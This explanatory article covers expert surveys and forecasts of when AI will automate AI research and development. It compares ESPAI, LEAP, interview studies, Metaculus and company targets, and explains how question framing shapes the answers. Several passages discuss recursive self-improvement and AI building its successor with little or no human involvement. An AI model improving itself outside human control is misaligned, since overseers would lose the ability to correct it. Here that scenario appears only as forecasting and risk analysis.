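# How soon AI could automate research: why experts disagree and how survey questions shape their answers

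## What are experts asked when they are asked how soon AI will automate research?

Research automation means that AI systems do tasks that human researchers now do. The term usually refers to designing, training and testing AI models, which AI companies call AI research and development (AI R&D). The subject draws attention because an AI that does this work could help build its own successor. Since 2016, survey teams have asked thousands of researchers when machines will be able to do such work, and individual answers range from a few years to centuries.

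Experts disagree partly because they are asked different questions. The AI that interviewers have in mind ranges from a better coding tool to a machine that can do everything a scientist does. Some interviewers ask for a date, some for a probability, and some let people talk about the next few years.

### The work that AI would take over

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, drew on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers to describe AI research as a loop of four stages: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

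A researcher might suspect that a language model would need less computation if it related each word to only some of the other words in a text, an approach called sparse attention. She first decides whether the idea deserves months of her time, then turns it into a prediction that an experiment could contradict. Designing the experiment is mostly programming. She writes a first working version, makes it fast enough to use and fixes the bugs. To run it, she has to reserve processors, start the training jobs and watch for crashes. She then works out whether the result supports her idea and, if not, why. A strange bug along the way can lead to a smaller investigation with its own hypotheses and experiments.

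Outside the loop, researchers also read other people's work and communicate with colleagues. The mix of tasks varies a good deal from person to person. One of Owen's interviewees kept a large spreadsheet just to schedule training jobs, while those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a task.

All eight described engineering and debugging as important and often very time-consuming. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, though these seem to take little dedicated time. So "half of research" can mean half of the hours or half of what makes a project succeed, and an AI that wrote all the code would come much closer to automating half of the hours.

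### Milestones, from faster coding to a loop without people

The weakest milestone in use is faster coding. An AI assistant completes lines, explains errors or drafts whole functions, and the researcher stays in charge of every step. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and they call this the "research speedup" stage. One interviewee pictured a tool that would let them code five times faster.

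A more demanding milestone is an agent that can implement an experiment someone has described to it. An agent is an AI system that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor. In the example Owen showed his interviewees, the agent receives the code and trained weights of existing models, replaces the attention mechanism with sparse attention, trains the models a little further and measures how well they perform. People still choose the experiment and interpret the result. Field and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "collaboration", in which AI handles sub-tasks and humans direct the overall work.

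Experts are also asked about whole projects rather than single experiments, and their answers depend a lot on what counts as success. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of its coauthors estimated in the same month how likely the same agent was to complete a research project by two standards. The high bar was a finished paper that would earn a favourable review from the researchers who had originally worked on the question. Seven of the twelve put the chance at 30% or less. The moderate bar required a novel and defensible answer, or work that impressed the reviewer, but did not require an acceptable finished paper. Only three put the chance of meeting that bar at 30% or less.

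Experts are also asked when AI will be able to do a researcher's full job. The best-known source for this question is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts asked some of these respondents when "AI researcher" would become fully automatable as an occupation, defined as when unaided machines can do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

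They also asked about two much broader milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. Both include AI research, and people sometimes use the HLMI date as the date for automating it. Owen, for example, wrote that most researchers saw at least an even chance of automating all AI researcher tasks by 2044, and noted in a footnote that this rests on answers about HLMI. Machines that can do every task can do research, but machines might be able to do research long before they can do every other task, such as wiring a house.

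The highest level of automation is a research loop without humans, in which AI systems choose the questions, run the experiments and use what they learn to build the next model. Field and colleagues call this "full loop automation". It could come before the milestones in the ESPAI definitions, because a loop that costs more than human researchers would still count as full automation but would fail the ESPAI's "more cheaply" test.

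The same term can refer to several of these milestones. Field and colleagues took the acronym ASARA, for AI systems that automate AI R&D, from an earlier writer who required that such systems be able to replace any remote R&D worker at a leading company. In their interviews, they loosened the definition to systems that "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, to avoid leading the participants. A good coding assistant might already meet the looser definition.

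### Why the date matters

Much of the interest in the date comes from an argument about feedback. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, which design still better ones, a scenario called an intelligence explosion. In the ESPAI version, if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was in the 41% to 60% band, as it had been in 2016 and 2022.

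The dispute is largely about whether progress is limited by researchers' time or by computing power. Automation would remove the first limit, but if computing power is scarce, a million automated researchers would have to share the same processors. *My AI Opinions*, a blog post of forecasts on Astral Codex Ten, describes this as one of the largest gaps in its writer's understanding. According to the post, nobody knows how progress behaves when there is far more talent than computing power, and self-improvement could fizzle out or "go vertical".

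ESPAI offers weak evidence on this point in favour of the sceptics. It asked respondents to imagine that only half as much of each input had gone into AI over the past decade. They thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have hurt progress most, and that halving researcher effort would have been among the least harmful changes. However, so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues think some may have misunderstood. The effect of halving the number of researchers is also a poor guide to the effect of multiplying it by a thousand.

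The interviews show a similar mixture. Only two of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. If those 20 are right, the date of automation determines how long governments and developers have to prepare, but even if the sceptics are right, it matters in roughly the way the arrival of any powerful research tool does.

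### Feasible or in use, helping or replacing

AI can reach a milestone in a laboratory years before it changes how anyone works. The ESPAI survey instructions were to "Think feasibility, not adoption", and an individual task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. A respondent could therefore call a task feasible by 2028 while expecting no lab to build the system. Owen's interviewees gave reasons why labs might hold back. Three thought that agents could use up computing power that a lab would rather use for experiments, and two said that researchers need to know their own code in detail to understand their results.

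Astral Codex Ten defines the "diffusion gap" in the wider economy as the time between when an AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when AI actually does half of them. The post gives a 50% chance that this gap will be shorter than ten years. The gap may well be shorter in AI research, since the people who build the systems are also their first users. It may also be harder for outsiders to see. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on this, half expected companies to keep for internal use any models that can do AI research.

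The line between assistance and full automation is a separate one. An assistant makes a worker more productive, while full automation removes the worker from the task. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that coding fills half of a ten-hour job. A tool that makes coding five times as fast cuts the job to six hours, five of other work and one of coding, so the whole goes about 1.7 times as fast. An agent that does all the coding in no time at all cuts it to five hours, a doubling. In general, if a share *s* of the hours speeds up by a factor *k*, the job as a whole speeds up by

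1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*),

and however large *k* becomes, the result stays below 1/(1 − *s*). Huge gains need *s* close to 1, which is why the distance between "most tasks" and "every task" counts for so much. The formula assumes that the remaining work stays as it is. One of Owen's interviewees warned that the real effect could be much larger or smaller than the hours suggest.

### Four ways to ask about one milestone

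Take the agent that implements a described experiment. An interviewer could ask about it in any of these ways:

- An open question with a horizon (the period that the question covers): "If you described an experiment to an AI agent, how much of the work do you expect it could do for you in the next five years?"
- A probability by a year, or fixed-years question: "How likely is it that within 10 years an AI agent will be able to implement, run and report an experiment from a written description? Within 20 years? Within 50?"
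- A year at a probability, or fixed-probabilities question: "In how many years will there be a 10% chance that an AI agent can implement, run and report an experiment from a written description? A 50% chance? A 90% chance?"
- A choice among scenarios: "Which will be closest to the truth at the end of 2031? (a) Agents suggest code and researchers assemble the experiment. (b) Agents carry out the experiment and researchers check each step. (c) Agents carry out the experiment and researchers rely on the report."

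Open questions bring out experts' reasons. Owen asked people which tasks in their own work were suited to automation in the next five years, why, and what the effects would be. Field and colleagues left the period vague: "How do you expect AI to accelerate AI R&D in the coming years?" But respondents to open questions choose their own milestones, so their answers can't be averaged when one talks about code completion and another about autonomous agents.

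Both numerical formats specify a milestone. The fixed-probabilities format gives respondents a set of probabilities and asks when the milestone will become that likely, while the other gives dates and asks how likely the milestone is by each one. ESPAI uses both formats, but each respondent sees only one. The Forecasting Research Institute used fixed probabilities when it asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group it questions repeatedly, when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives a 50% chance that AI will reach this 80% success rate by 2030. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gives 2028, and the median member of the public gives 2037.

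LEAP has also used scenarios, with slow, moderate or rapid progress by the end of 2030. Each scenario combines several developments. The rapid one includes both AI that compresses years of research into days or weeks and AI that writes prize-worthy novels, so a panellist who expects the first but not the second has to decide which matters more. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the framing, with its three fixed options, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. Panellists estimated what share of the panel would later pick each scenario as the best match, so an answer of 20% for rapid progress means that the panellist expected 20% of the panel to pick it, not that they gave it a 20% chance of happening.

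Some pollsters instead ask respondents to choose from a set of time ranges. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% of respondents in a small poll of 103 researchers said self-improving AI already exists, and 2.9% said it never will.

### From answers to a forecast

A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. A fuller forecast is a curve of the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each future year. For AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, the writer of Astral Codex Ten gives three points on his curve, with a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The 2034 date alone would omit the 25% chance he gives that such AI won't arrive by 2045.

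Grace and colleagues build such curves from three answers per person. They fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points. Then they average everyone's curves year by year and find where the average crosses 50%. Because a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never come. The average can also cross 50% at a date that nobody finds especially likely. For example, if one expert gives a 90% chance by 2035 and another gives 10%, their average is 50% by 2035.

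Other surveyors report the median, which has half of the answers above it and half below, and show the spread with the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a LEAP question on whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less and a quarter at 81% or more, so the interquartile range runs from 30% to 81%. This range measures how much the experts disagree with each other, while the slope of each expert's own curve shows how unsure that expert is.

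Curves also make it possible to test the questions, because fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions ask for points on the same curve. A respondent with settled views should give matching answers to both. If random halves of a sample see different formats and their dates differ by more than chance allows, the format caused the difference. A difference caused by wording or format when the questions ask about the same thing is called a framing effect. It can be hard to establish that two questions do ask about the same thing. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest ESPAI round, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2042 for HLMI and in 2098 for FAOL. The gap is a framing effect only to the extent that "every task" and "every occupation" mean the same thing. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not say what caused it.

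Anchoring occurs when a number mentioned beforehand influences a later estimate. An interviewer who says "in the next five years" may anchor a researcher's estimate this way. The phrase also limits the question to those five years, so a researcher who answers that they expect little automation in that period hasn't said what they expect after that.

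## How far apart are the forecasts, and do they forecast the same thing?

In spring 2026, a co-founder of a leading AI company thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That same spring, a panel of experts expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that matches people across most kinds of work, to arrive around 2050. These dates are more than twenty years apart partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they had different milestones in mind. Some of the best-known dates also aren't forecasts.

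### Dates from the companies and the modellers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. A target is a plan, with no probability attached. Managers may pick a date they think they have a 90% chance of meeting, or one they expect to miss, because an ambitious date motivates staff and impresses investors. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, outsiders therefore won't be able to score the date as a bad forecast.

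In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI successor being built without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?* describes the 60% more carefully, as the chance that an AI system will be capable of building its successor this way. A company could have such a system and still keep its researchers at work.

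Anthropic's own claim is vaguer. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said in June 2026 that AI may be on the cusp of recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and build their successors with little human input. "On the cusp" gives no date, and requiring little human input is a weaker condition than Clark's requirement of none.

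In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a paper on the pace of AI. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026). This date depends on past trends continuing, and it is unclear from the researchers' wording how likely they think that is.

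Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use a model instead. Their first milestone is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would fire its human software engineers rather than give up using AI for coding. An AI could meet this definition even if people still chose all the experiments. The original model estimated how much computing power such an AI would need, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It relied on measurements by the organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. The 2026 update slightly shortened the project's timelines, and its forecasters became somewhat more confident because they thought their model and evidence had improved.

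METR's Thomas Kwa built a simpler version of this model, described in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026). The 99% is the share of the work that is automated, not a probability. People would therefore still do some of the research. If they did 1% of the original hours at their old speed, research could become at most 100 times as fast.

### A forecasting platform and an opinion poll

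Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who wants to take part. In July 2026, its combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Each question has its own tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and RAND researchers checked, notes that some of Metaculus's AGI criteria include robotics. A system that automated all of OpenAI's research but couldn't control a robot would not meet those criteria.

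The newest figures come from an online poll run by the publication Cybernews from 1 to 9 October 2026, the same poll of 103 researchers in which about a quarter said self-improving AI already exists. The pollsters described self-improving AI as a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with less human intervention. Playtech reports that another 21.4% expected this within two years and 35% in three to 25 years. Together with "already exists" and "never", those answers account for 85.5% of respondents. If the rest had no opinion, the middle respondent among those who gave one expected self-improving AI within two years. If the rest all thought it would take longer than 25 years, the middle respondent falls in the band from three to 25 years, which is too wide to be useful.

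More respondents to the Cybernews poll thought that self-improving AI exists (26.2%) than thought that AGI does (22.3%). They may have been thinking of today's coding assistants, which help to build better models. Only 5.9% said that superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best human experts, exists, and 69.6% thought it would take a technological breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The poll is small, and 43.7% of its respondents came from Europe, so it is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. It is probably the survey that Sandle (2026) covered on 7 November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. He reported that more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which matches the Cybernews poll, where 39.2% wanted to slow it and 15.7% to suspend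 it.

### Who sits on the LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most systematic of these efforts because the same people repeatedly answer precisely worded questions. The Forecasting Research Institute began it in June 2025 and plans monthly rounds, called waves, through 2028.

At its launch the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Most of the economists and just over half of the computer scientists were professors. Only 20 of the experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the people closest to the most advanced systems have little effect on the expert median. This could be a weakness, because they see unreleased models, or it could protect the median from company optimism. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of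 the public, whose answers it weights to match the US population.

For a quantity, such as a benchmark score in 2030, panellists usually give a central value, a low value they think it has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. For an event, they can give the years by which it becomes 25%, 50% and 75% likely. They also explain their reasons in writing, and these explanations came to 1.7 million words over the first three waves. The institute reports the median answer for each group.

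The three scenarios for 2030 are an exception. Panellists predicted votes on these, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out, so their answers can't be compared with other forecasters' probabilities.

### Wave 4: signs of automated research

The Forecasting Research Institute designed Wave 4 of its survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, around the idea that AI could cause an explosion of capabilities by improving AI development. The highlights in its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cover developments that might accompany or precede research automation, but they give no date for the automation itself.

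Of the survey's benchmarks, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, is the closest to research. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A good score would show that AI can write difficult code, but choosing a hypothesis or interpreting a strange result takes other skills.

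Another question concerned the share of new hires at the 15 top technology companies who had at most a year of experience. That share was about 7%, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected it to be 7.8% at the end of 2040, while superforecasters expected 10%. Some panellists attributed the low share to AI and others to the wider economy, so even a correct forecast would be weak evidence about automation.

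The institute also asked how much leading AI companies would be worth per employee, on the theory that AI lets a firm grow without hiring. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030, about 40% above the $14.2 million of late 2025, and $32 million by the end of 2040. Even for 2026, the median expert saw a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. Changes in share prices could produce either result without any change in how research is done.

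In a more extreme version of the same idea, panellists forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. The median dates for a 50% chance were close together: the end of 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters. All three groups gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has predicted ten-person companies worth a billion dollars "pretty soon". His prediction is less bold than it sounds next to LEAP's dates, because his companies would need only a tenth of the value and could have twice as many people.

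Experts expected large data centres worldwide to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters said 86 and the public 83. Capacity would help determine whether automated researchers had enough computing power for their experiments, though much of it would serve other customers.

### Wave 8: when will the panel agree that AGI exists?

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a direct question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available system that meets two criteria. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

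Panellists first estimated the probability that more than half of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. Panellists then forecast the year this would happen, assuming that it would. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2047.

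These dates assume agreement before 2100, so they are earlier than the overall forecast. An expert who gives an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it does happen by then, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 gives only a 40% overall chance by 2050, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The same calculation gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, around 2058 if it rises evenly between those years. This is approximate, since the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median date may be different people.

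A footnote in the same post describes AGI as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and the best person in a field is harder to beat than someone at the 90th percentile. Forecasters are also predicting the panel's verdict, not directly what the machine can do. In the Cybernews poll, some researchers said AGI exists and others said it can't be built, so experts may argue for years about whether a system qualifies.

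Two other Wave 8 questions are less ambiguous. In one, panellists forecast when AI would reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks, which METR's tests measure. In the other, they forecast the longest tasks on which AI would reach that rate by the end of 2026. The medians for this second question were close, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. So the groups nearly agreed about the coming months, even though their median dates for eight-hour tasks ranged from 2028 to 2037.

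### Which dates can be compared

| Who | Milestone | Condition | Date or probability | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | None stated | March 2028, as a target | September 2026 |
| Jack Clark | AI able to build its successor without people | None | About 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | May 2026 |
| Hinton, Bengio and others | AI automates months-long research projects | Trends continue | Possible by mid-2028 | September 2026 |
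| Kwa | AI does 99% of AI R&D | The model's assumptions hold | About 2032 | February 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | None | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Cybernews respondents | Self-improving AI with less human intervention | None | Exists: 26.2%; within two years: 21.4%; in 3–25 years: 35% (shares of respondents) | October 2026 |
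| LEAP experts | Most panellists agree AGI exists | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Most panellists agree AGI exists | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | 50% by 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP experts | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | None | 50% by 2030 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | None | 50% by 2028 | April–May 2026 |
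| LEAP public | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | None | 50% by 2037 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | None | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | November–December 2025 |
| LEAP experts | Three $10 billion companies with at most five employees each | None | 50% by end of 2032 | November–December 2025 |
| LEAP experts | Share of new hires with at most a year of experience | None | 7.8% at end of 2040 | November–December 2025 |
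| LEAP experts | Value per employee at top AI companies | None | $20 million by end of 2030 | November–December 2025 |
| LEAP experts | Capacity of large data centres | None | 92 gigawatts by end of 2030 | November–December 2025 |

Only rows in which different LEAP groups answered the same question can be compared directly. On eight-hour tasks, the seven-year gap between the median expert and the median member of the public is a real difference of opinion, as is the two-year gap between experts and superforecasters.

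Clark's 2028 and LEAP's 2050 are much harder to compare. An AI could build its successor without being able to do a lawyer's job, so Clark's milestone doesn't require LEAP's. LEAP's milestone doesn't require Clark's either, because a system that does 90% of an AI researcher's tasks may still need a person for the rest. Someone could believe both forecasts if they expect self-improving AI to arrive soon but then improve slowly. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can't believe both, because an AI that rapidly improves itself would presumably learn law long before 2050. How much Clark and the panel disagree therefore depends on how fast each expects AI to improve once it can build its successor, which neither forecast includes.

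The two rows about task length conflict more sharply. Two months of full-time work is about 320 hours, 40 times as long as an eight-hour task, or a little over five doublings. The Attack Surface cites analysts who find that task length has doubled about every four months since 2024, and at that rate five doublings take a little under two years. So if AI can automate two-month projects by mid-2028, it should handle eight-hour tasks equally reliably by about autumn 2026. The median LEAP expert gave 2030 for an 80% success rate on those tasks. The two views can't both be right unless the extrapolations assume much lower reliability or much faster growth.

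A stricter definition can come with an earlier forecast. The latest ESPAI round put high-level machine intelligence at 2042, eight years before LEAP's date, even though ESPAI's definition includes physical work, which LEAP leaves out, and requires machines to cost no more than human workers. The surveys differ in population, date and wording, and the two headline figures alone can't separate the effects of these differences.

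### Disagreement on the same LEAP question

Forecasts vary widely even when everyone answers the same question. On the hard programming problems, the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. The top quarter of experts expected drugs discovered by AI to make up at least 50% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected 10% or less. On the Millennium Prize question, the experts' median answer was 60%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 30% to 81%.

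The AGI dates of 2039 and 2065 describe the typical expert's own uncertainty, not the range of forecasts across experts. The institute's summary of Wave 8 doesn't report how far apart the experts' individual median years were, so the panel could be more divided than those 26 years suggest.

Across all questions in LEAP's early waves, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them each account for roughly half of the total variation. In terms of variance, the usual measure of spread, this is

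total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts.

If disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contribute equally to the variance, bringing all the experts to the same central forecast would halve it. But the standard deviation, which is in the original units such as years or percentage points, would shrink by only about 29%, because it is the square root of the variance. The forecast would still be very uncertain. The equal split is an average over many topics, so the split for research automation could differ.

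The experts' professions explain little of the disagreement, which is far larger within each field than between the fields' averages. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on each question about AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold the institute used.

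Superforecasters do not consistently predict faster or slower progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in Wave 4, experts tended to predict more progress when the two groups disagreed. But in Wave 8, superforecasters gave earlier median dates than experts for both eight-hour tasks and AGI.

Some of the spread could be noise, if panellists would give a different number on another day. Wave 8 offers a partial check, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's impact by 2040 that they had also answered nine months earlier. They assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of participants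 stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One point is a generous margin when most answers lie near 8, but the result suggests many panellists hold fairly stable views.

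## What did AI researchers say when asked about the next five years?

In 2024 David Owen of the research institute Epoch AI asked eight AI researchers which parts of their work AI would take over in the next five years, and why. Two other teams have run similar interviews, one with five researchers and the other with 25. None of the interviewers asked how likely a milestone was by a given year, so their results can't go into a table of forecasts. But the results do show how researchers get from what AI can do now to what they expect of it, which such tables leave out.

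### Eight researchers and a five-year window

Owen interviewed each participant for an hour. He found them through their publications, his professional contacts and referrals. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Owen asked about the five years ending in 2029, and naming that period may have influenced their answers.

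Two of the eight were pessimistic. They thought coding assistants would keep improving but would affect research only modestly, and one called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an optimistic upper limit. Four were somewhat optimistic. They expected more helpful assistants, such as a better version of the coding tool Copilot or a program that checks code for common mistakes, but thought AI would fully automate few of their tasks.

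The other two were extremely optimistic. They thought that by 2029 a researcher would describe an experiment in ordinary language, and an agent would write the code and run it. One of them imagined that the same model might also manage the next big training run. Judging by how these two spent their time, such an agent could do half or more of their current work.

The forecasts are closer together than their labels suggest. As calculated earlier, halving the hours a researcher's work takes doubles her speed. The outlooks therefore range from at most 1.5 times the 2024 output, for the pessimist who gave a figure, to twice the 2024 output or somewhat more. Most participants also stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions and were describing the most likely scenario. A somewhat optimistic researcher could therefore have thought there was a real chance of the extremely optimistic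 outcome, or of the pessimistic one.

Two out of eight is also poor evidence that a quarter of AI researchers were extremely optimistic. Owen didn't choose his participants at random, and even if he had, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 3% to 65%.

All eight participants agreed that engineering would be automated first. They thought AI could write the first version of an experiment, fix bugs and monitor training runs much more easily than it could choose a research direction or interpret results. They were less sure about the tasks in between, such as making code run efficiently or planning an experiment in detail. Supervisors already hand detailed planning to their students, which suggests that someone else can do it separately, but the participants disagreed about how formulaic it is.

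In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a shorter account of the same study, Owen (2024) concludes that the participants disagreed mostly about when AI would master engineering, and much less about which tasks mattered. The five years aren't over, but according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), research staff at leading AI companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding.

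### The five obstacles

When Owen asked what made research hard to automate, his participants named five weaknesses of AI. Some who named a weakness also expected AI to improve on it substantially within five years.

| Obstacle | Participants who raised it | Of these, expected substantial improvement within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 |
| Long-context reasoning | 3 | 1 |
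| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 |

Reliability matters because research involves a lot of failure. Suppose an agent tests a new model design and reports that it didn't work. The design may be bad, or the agent may have made a coding mistake. To find out, the researcher has to inspect the agent's work, and if that takes as long as doing the experiment herself, she has saved no time. One participant added that a human engineer can explain what a piece of code was meant to do, while an AI's explanation has less to do with the original intention. Unreliability does less harm in debugging, where it is usually easier to check whether a fix worked.

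A researcher does open-ended planning when she has a goal but no instructions. One participant gave the example of a model that scores 75% on a test when the team needs 80%, where the agent must work out how to close the gap. This participant expected such tasks to be more common in the real world and harder to automate. The later paper *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the best agents' poor performance on this kind of work as an unresolved bottleneck, but leaves open whether AI needs to overcome it to improve itself.

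The third obstacle concerns the context, the text a model can take in at once. AI companies were advertising contexts of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for an entire codebase. One participant objected that being able to take in a text doesn't mean being able to use it. A model could process every file in a project and still not detect that a change in one file breaks another.

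The participants used "deep reasoning" to mean following the consequences of a decision through many connected parts of a system. Their example was writing low-level code for the graphics processors that train AI models. The programmer must organise the calculations to suit both the mathematics of deep learning and the physical design of the chip. One participant found the reasoning of GPT-4, then among the strongest models, "a little bit too shallow" for this.

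Novelty is a problem because models do worse on tasks that differ a lot from their training data, and frontier research consists largely of such tasks. For example, some training methods work only on very large models, so few people have ever used them. Other knowledge never gets written down. One participant spent much of their time dealing with faults in large computing clusters, which researchers rarely describe in their papers.

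Nobody who raised deep reasoning or novelty, which researchers need to form hypotheses and interpret results, expected much improvement in them by 2029. That fits the participants' view that engineering would be automated first. The numbers in the table should be read with some caution, though, because Owen asked an open question. A researcher who didn't mention novelty may have thought it unimportant, or may not have thought of it during the hour.

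### Would a capable agent save much time?

Owen then showed his participants two sample tasks that were too hard for the AI systems of the time. One was the sparse attention experiment described earlier, and the other involved a bug in which operations on a graphics processor interfere with each other's timing. He asked how much of their time they could save if an AI could do tasks like these.

Five of the eight participants thought that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would speed up research significantly. One estimated that it would save 60% of their time. The other three saw little benefit, and one of them expected to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". For debugging, six participants expected a meaningful speedup and two doubted it.

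These researchers judged the same agent, but they do different work. The participant who mentioned 60% had spent at least a month implementing different versions of sparse attention, so the sample task closely matched that work. The participant who expected to save hours or days considered the same task fairly simple. This researcher had the most trouble with bugs that produce mathematically wrong results but no error message.

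The two participants who were pessimistic about the next five years were also the ones who doubted that solving the sample tasks would do much for research. Owen points out that they may therefore expect the same progress in AI as everyone else. If a survey had asked all eight when an agent would be able to implement an experiment from a description, a pessimist and an optimist could have given the same year and still disagreed about whether research would then speed up. Their disagreement is partly about how useful such an agent would be, and its arrival wouldn't settle that.

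One of the pessimists thought that the gain would stay below about 50% as long as AI only helped researchers do their work, but that progress could accelerate suddenly and substantially if AI could replace them in that work. Six of the eight doubted that AI would become this capable in the near future, but most of the group agreed that the effect would be large if it did.

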